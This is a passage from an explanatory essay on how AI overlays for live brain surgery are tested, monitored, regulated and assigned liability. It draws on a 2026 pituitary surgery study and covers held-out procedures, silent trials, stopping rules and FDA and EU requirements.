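On 27 August 2026, the hospital announced what it called the first brain operation guided live by AI (Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight*). The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* reported that the operation took place in May and that the hospital had not released accuracy figures or the size of the trial. However, the preprint giving the trial's size had been public since June.

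This operation was part of the same study, as the Pituitary Foundation reported in a September article written with Hani Marcus, the surgeon who led the operations. The operation appears to have been the first in the series, since the hospital presented it as the first use and its description of the patient fits the study's first case. If so, the system drew the sella over part of the carotid region during this operation.

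The patient's sight improved, but the charity brainstrust cautions that a single case can't show that the AI was the reason. The claim to be first also needs qualifying, because Khan and colleagues cite an earlier project that used AI to draw boxes around structures during live pituitary surgery. They claim only that theirs is the first series of live brain operations with outlines drawn pixel by pixel that also reports clinical results and how the team used the system.

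### Holding out whole procedures

Before a new procedure is performed on its first patient, developers can simulate it by leaving an existing procedure out of the training data and testing on it. Khan and colleagues held out whole patients, training on 97 and testing on 13. The RobustMIS competition went further and held out a whole type of bowel operation, although it tested accuracy and not confidence.

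One held-out procedure might be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to hold out several in turn. Suppose a developer has recordings of five procedures and trains the overlay five times, leaving out a different one each time. When the display shows 95% confidence, the outlines for the missing procedure are right 93%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 71% of the time. The average is 87%, but the 71% is the more useful warning. If the new procedure is no more unusual than these five, there is a one in six chance that its result will be the worst of the six, below 71%. A search found no surgical study that rotated through procedures like this and measured calibration.

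Developers can also test a system on altered recordings. *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery* lists changes that disrupt models for pituitary video, including bleeding, a dirty lens, and a different endoscope, white balance or surgical style. Software can easily imitate a dirty lens or a change in white balance, but it can't easily imitate a view from the other side of the organ.

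Results from a held-out test apply only to the version of the model that was tested. After their test, Khan and colleagues retrained the model on all 110 patients, then added each trial patient to the training data. This makes good use of scarce recordings, but the published test figures are for an earlier version that no patient's surgeon ever saw.

### Running the system unseen

In a *silent trial*, the system runs during live operations and stores its outlines and scores, but nobody in the theatre sees them, so a wrong outline can't mislead the surgeon. The surgeon's own choices also show how people perform without the overlay. A search found no silent trial of a surgical overlay that measured calibration. The pituitary team could have collected some of this evidence with little extra work, because the display stayed off until somebody pressed the pedal and the system could have stored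 its output until then.

The difficulty is finding out which outlines were right. Suppose a hospital runs an overlay silently in 20 operations, but the surgeon exposes the artery in only 12. The outline is right in 11 of those. Depending on the other eight, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 55% (11 of 20) to 95% (19 of 20), before allowing for chance. The exposed arteries may also be the easier ones to find. Checking the artery's position with a Doppler probe in every operation would supply most of the missing results.

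A silent trial also can't show how surgeons will respond to the overlay. Once they can see it, they may hold the camera where the outline looks steadiest, which changes the images the model receives. Some cases with the overlay visible are therefore still necessary, but they can come after the silent cases have ruled out gross errors.

### Staging the loss of guidance

Simulation can supply failures that probably won't occur in a small live study. If guidance failed in 1% of operations, observing 19 failures would take about 1,900 operations. On a simulator, 19 surgeons could each lose guidance partway through an operation, producing that many failures in a few days. *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* recruited 19 surgeons for simulated operations, but it compared whole operations with and without AI and did not describe removing the guidance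 during an operation. A search found no study that did.

The drills described earlier could serve as such a test if a computer chose the type and time of each failure at random. Some runs should have no failure, or the surgeons will spend the whole session waiting for one. The most useful measurement is probably how close the instrument comes to the artery before the surgeon stops, because a slow reaction at a safe distance does no harm. The results would show how surgeons respond to failures, but not how often failures happen.

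### Setting limits in advance

A rule agreed beforehand makes it harder to explain away an early error, which is tempting once an operation is under way and mostly going well. The table shows how often three simple rules would pause an overlay within its first ten operations.

| Pause after | If true accuracy is 95% | If it is 85% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first wrong outline | 40% | 80% | 97% |
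| The second | 9% | 46% | 85% |
| The third | 1% | 18% | 62% |

The second rule looks like a fair compromise. It would rarely pause an overlay that is right 95% of the time, as displayed, and would usually pause one that is right only 70% of the time. In the invented series, where three of the first ten outlines were wrong, it would have paused the overlay before the third error. The pause percentages already allow for checking after every operation, because the number of errors can only rise. If a hospital instead recalculated a 95% confidence interval after each case and paused as soon as the interval excluded the displayed figure, its false alarm rate would exceed the 5% it might expect.

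The study can continue during a pause if the hospital hides the outlines and lets the system run silently, so even the strictest rule has little downside. If a wrong outline nearly leads to an injury, the hospital should probably turn off the display at once, whatever the count.

A search found no live overlay study with a limit of this kind. Khan and colleagues set no formal threshold beforehand, though they considered a Dice score of about 70% a reasonable minimum for the sella. The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 to 100%. In their test, the sella scored 86.4% and the carotid arteries scored 21.8%. The first patient's surgeon saw only the sella outline, and the team added the carotids later. If the 70% minimum had applied to every structure, the carotid outlines would have had to pass a new test before the team added them.

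### Updating the estimate after each case

With partial pooling, a hospital can revise its estimate of the overlay's accuracy after every operation, but changes to the model complicate this. In the invented series, the overlay was right in 7 of the first 10 operations and in all of the next 10. If its developers had retrained it on the first ten recordings before the next ten operations, the combined 17 of 20 would describe neither version. The new version's record, 10 of 10, is compatible with an accuracy as low as 69%. If the developers give the old version's results half weight, counting them as five cases instead of ten, the estimate for the new version is (3.5 + 10)/15, or 90%.

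Running the new version on the first ten recordings would not be a valid test, because it was trained on them. Each recording can test the model fairly only before it joins the training data. So retraining has to come last, after the team has recorded the model's outline and score, had an expert judge them, and updated the estimate. A search found no surgical study that updated a calibration estimate in this way. Khan and colleagues updated the model between operating sessions but did not publish a running estimate of how far to trust its score.

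### What a report should contain

The number of patients comes first in the list below because every other figure depends on it. The right-hand column shows what the pituitary study published.

| Item | What readers need | Pituitary study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Number enrolled and number in which the system ran, with hospitals, surgeons and model versions | 8 enrolled, 6 with the system running, one hospital, one lead surgeon, version given for each |
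| Calibration | Stated confidence against the share correct, with intervals that treat patients as the unit | Not reported |
| Answer rate | Share of operations, and of the views that matter, in which the system gave an output | 6 of 8 operations; views not reported |
| Error on answered cases | Wrong outputs among those shown, for each structure | A short description of each case |
| OOD tests | Which unfamiliar inputs the researchers tried, and how many the system flagged | No test of a detector; two recurrent tumours described |
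| Disengagement events | When guidance stopped, why, whether the team received notice and what it did next | Two failures before surgery, with the cause and the repair |

A report with no disengagement events should give the hours of use, because zero events in six short sessions means little. The gaps in the last column are understandable in a feasibility study but would be harder to excuse in the next study.

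### What regulators require

In the United States, the FDA usually clears AI surgical tools because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. According to Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, new kinds of device with low to moderate risk take the De Novo route, and those with the highest risk need premarket approval, which is rare for surgical AI. In every case, the manufacturer must state an intended use and provide evidence that matches it.

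A manufacturer that expects to update its device can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Recalibrating an overlay's scores after every 50 operations might fit such a plan. Adding a new operation probably wouldn't, because the changes generally have to stay within the device's intended use.

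The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers them from design to monitoring after sale, has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that completing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The same list includes a first draft on generative AI and final guidance on applications for surgical robots. In the draft on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to report performance with its statistical uncertainty and encourages them to plan for monitoring. The draft doesn't set a required level of calibration or a minimum number of patients for a new procedure, and FDA guidance isn't binding even when final.

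In the European Union, medical device law already requires clinical evidence for a device's stated purpose and monitoring after sale. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body has to assess. Most surgical overlays would fall into this group. The manufacturer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and design the system so that users can stay alert to automation bias. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, so the date may have changed.

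Surgeons have begun to propose rules of their own. The paper by Guzman and colleagues is a working draft on the committee website of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). It sorts surgical technology into three levels of risk. Real-time guidance under human oversight falls in the middle level, and AI navigation of critical anatomy in the highest, so an overlay that outlines an artery could fit either. The draft recommends limits for intervention at the middle level and automatic shutdown at the highest. An automatic shutdown could itself disengage the system abruptly unless it waits for a safe point.

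The draft also has an "X" where it should state how many procedures a trial of a high-risk system needs. In a margin note, a reviewer asks whether "continuous" monitoring means constant or periodic checks. For an operation that a hospital performs 20 times a year, a monthly report would cover one or two patients.

### Who is liable outside the validated procedures?

Courts have decided few cases about surgical AI, though the lawsuits over TruDi, among others, might change this. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, also on the SAGES site, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues set out how existing law could apply. They describe three parties who might share the blame if a surgeon used an overlay in an operation nobody had tested it for.

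The developer could be liable for failing to warn users of a known limit, such as a surgical approach absent from the tests. The hospital could be negligent if it used a system not approved for that clinical context, or failed to monitor it. The surgeon could be negligent for following advice that a reasonably careful colleague would have recognised as wrong. Contracts may move some of the cost between the developer and the hospital. Surgeons mostly accept final responsibility for the patient, and courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty software.

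If the system displayed 95% confidence, a surgeon could argue that the figure made it reasonable to trust the outline. The patient's lawyer could answer that the instructions limited the system to another approach. A notice such as "approach not tested" would weaken the surgeon's argument and strengthen the developer's. Developers therefore have a legal reason as well as a clinical one to display the notice, and they might be tempted to display it too often.

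Warnings depend on people reading them, so Hashimoto and colleagues recommend building the limits into the product. Their example is a qualified clinician who applies a tool trained on patients with Crohn's disease to ulcerative colitis, a similar but distinct condition. For an overlay, the booking check described earlier could lock the display when the planned approach isn't on the tested list. The system could still record its outlines during those operations without showing them, which would supply the cases needed to test it.
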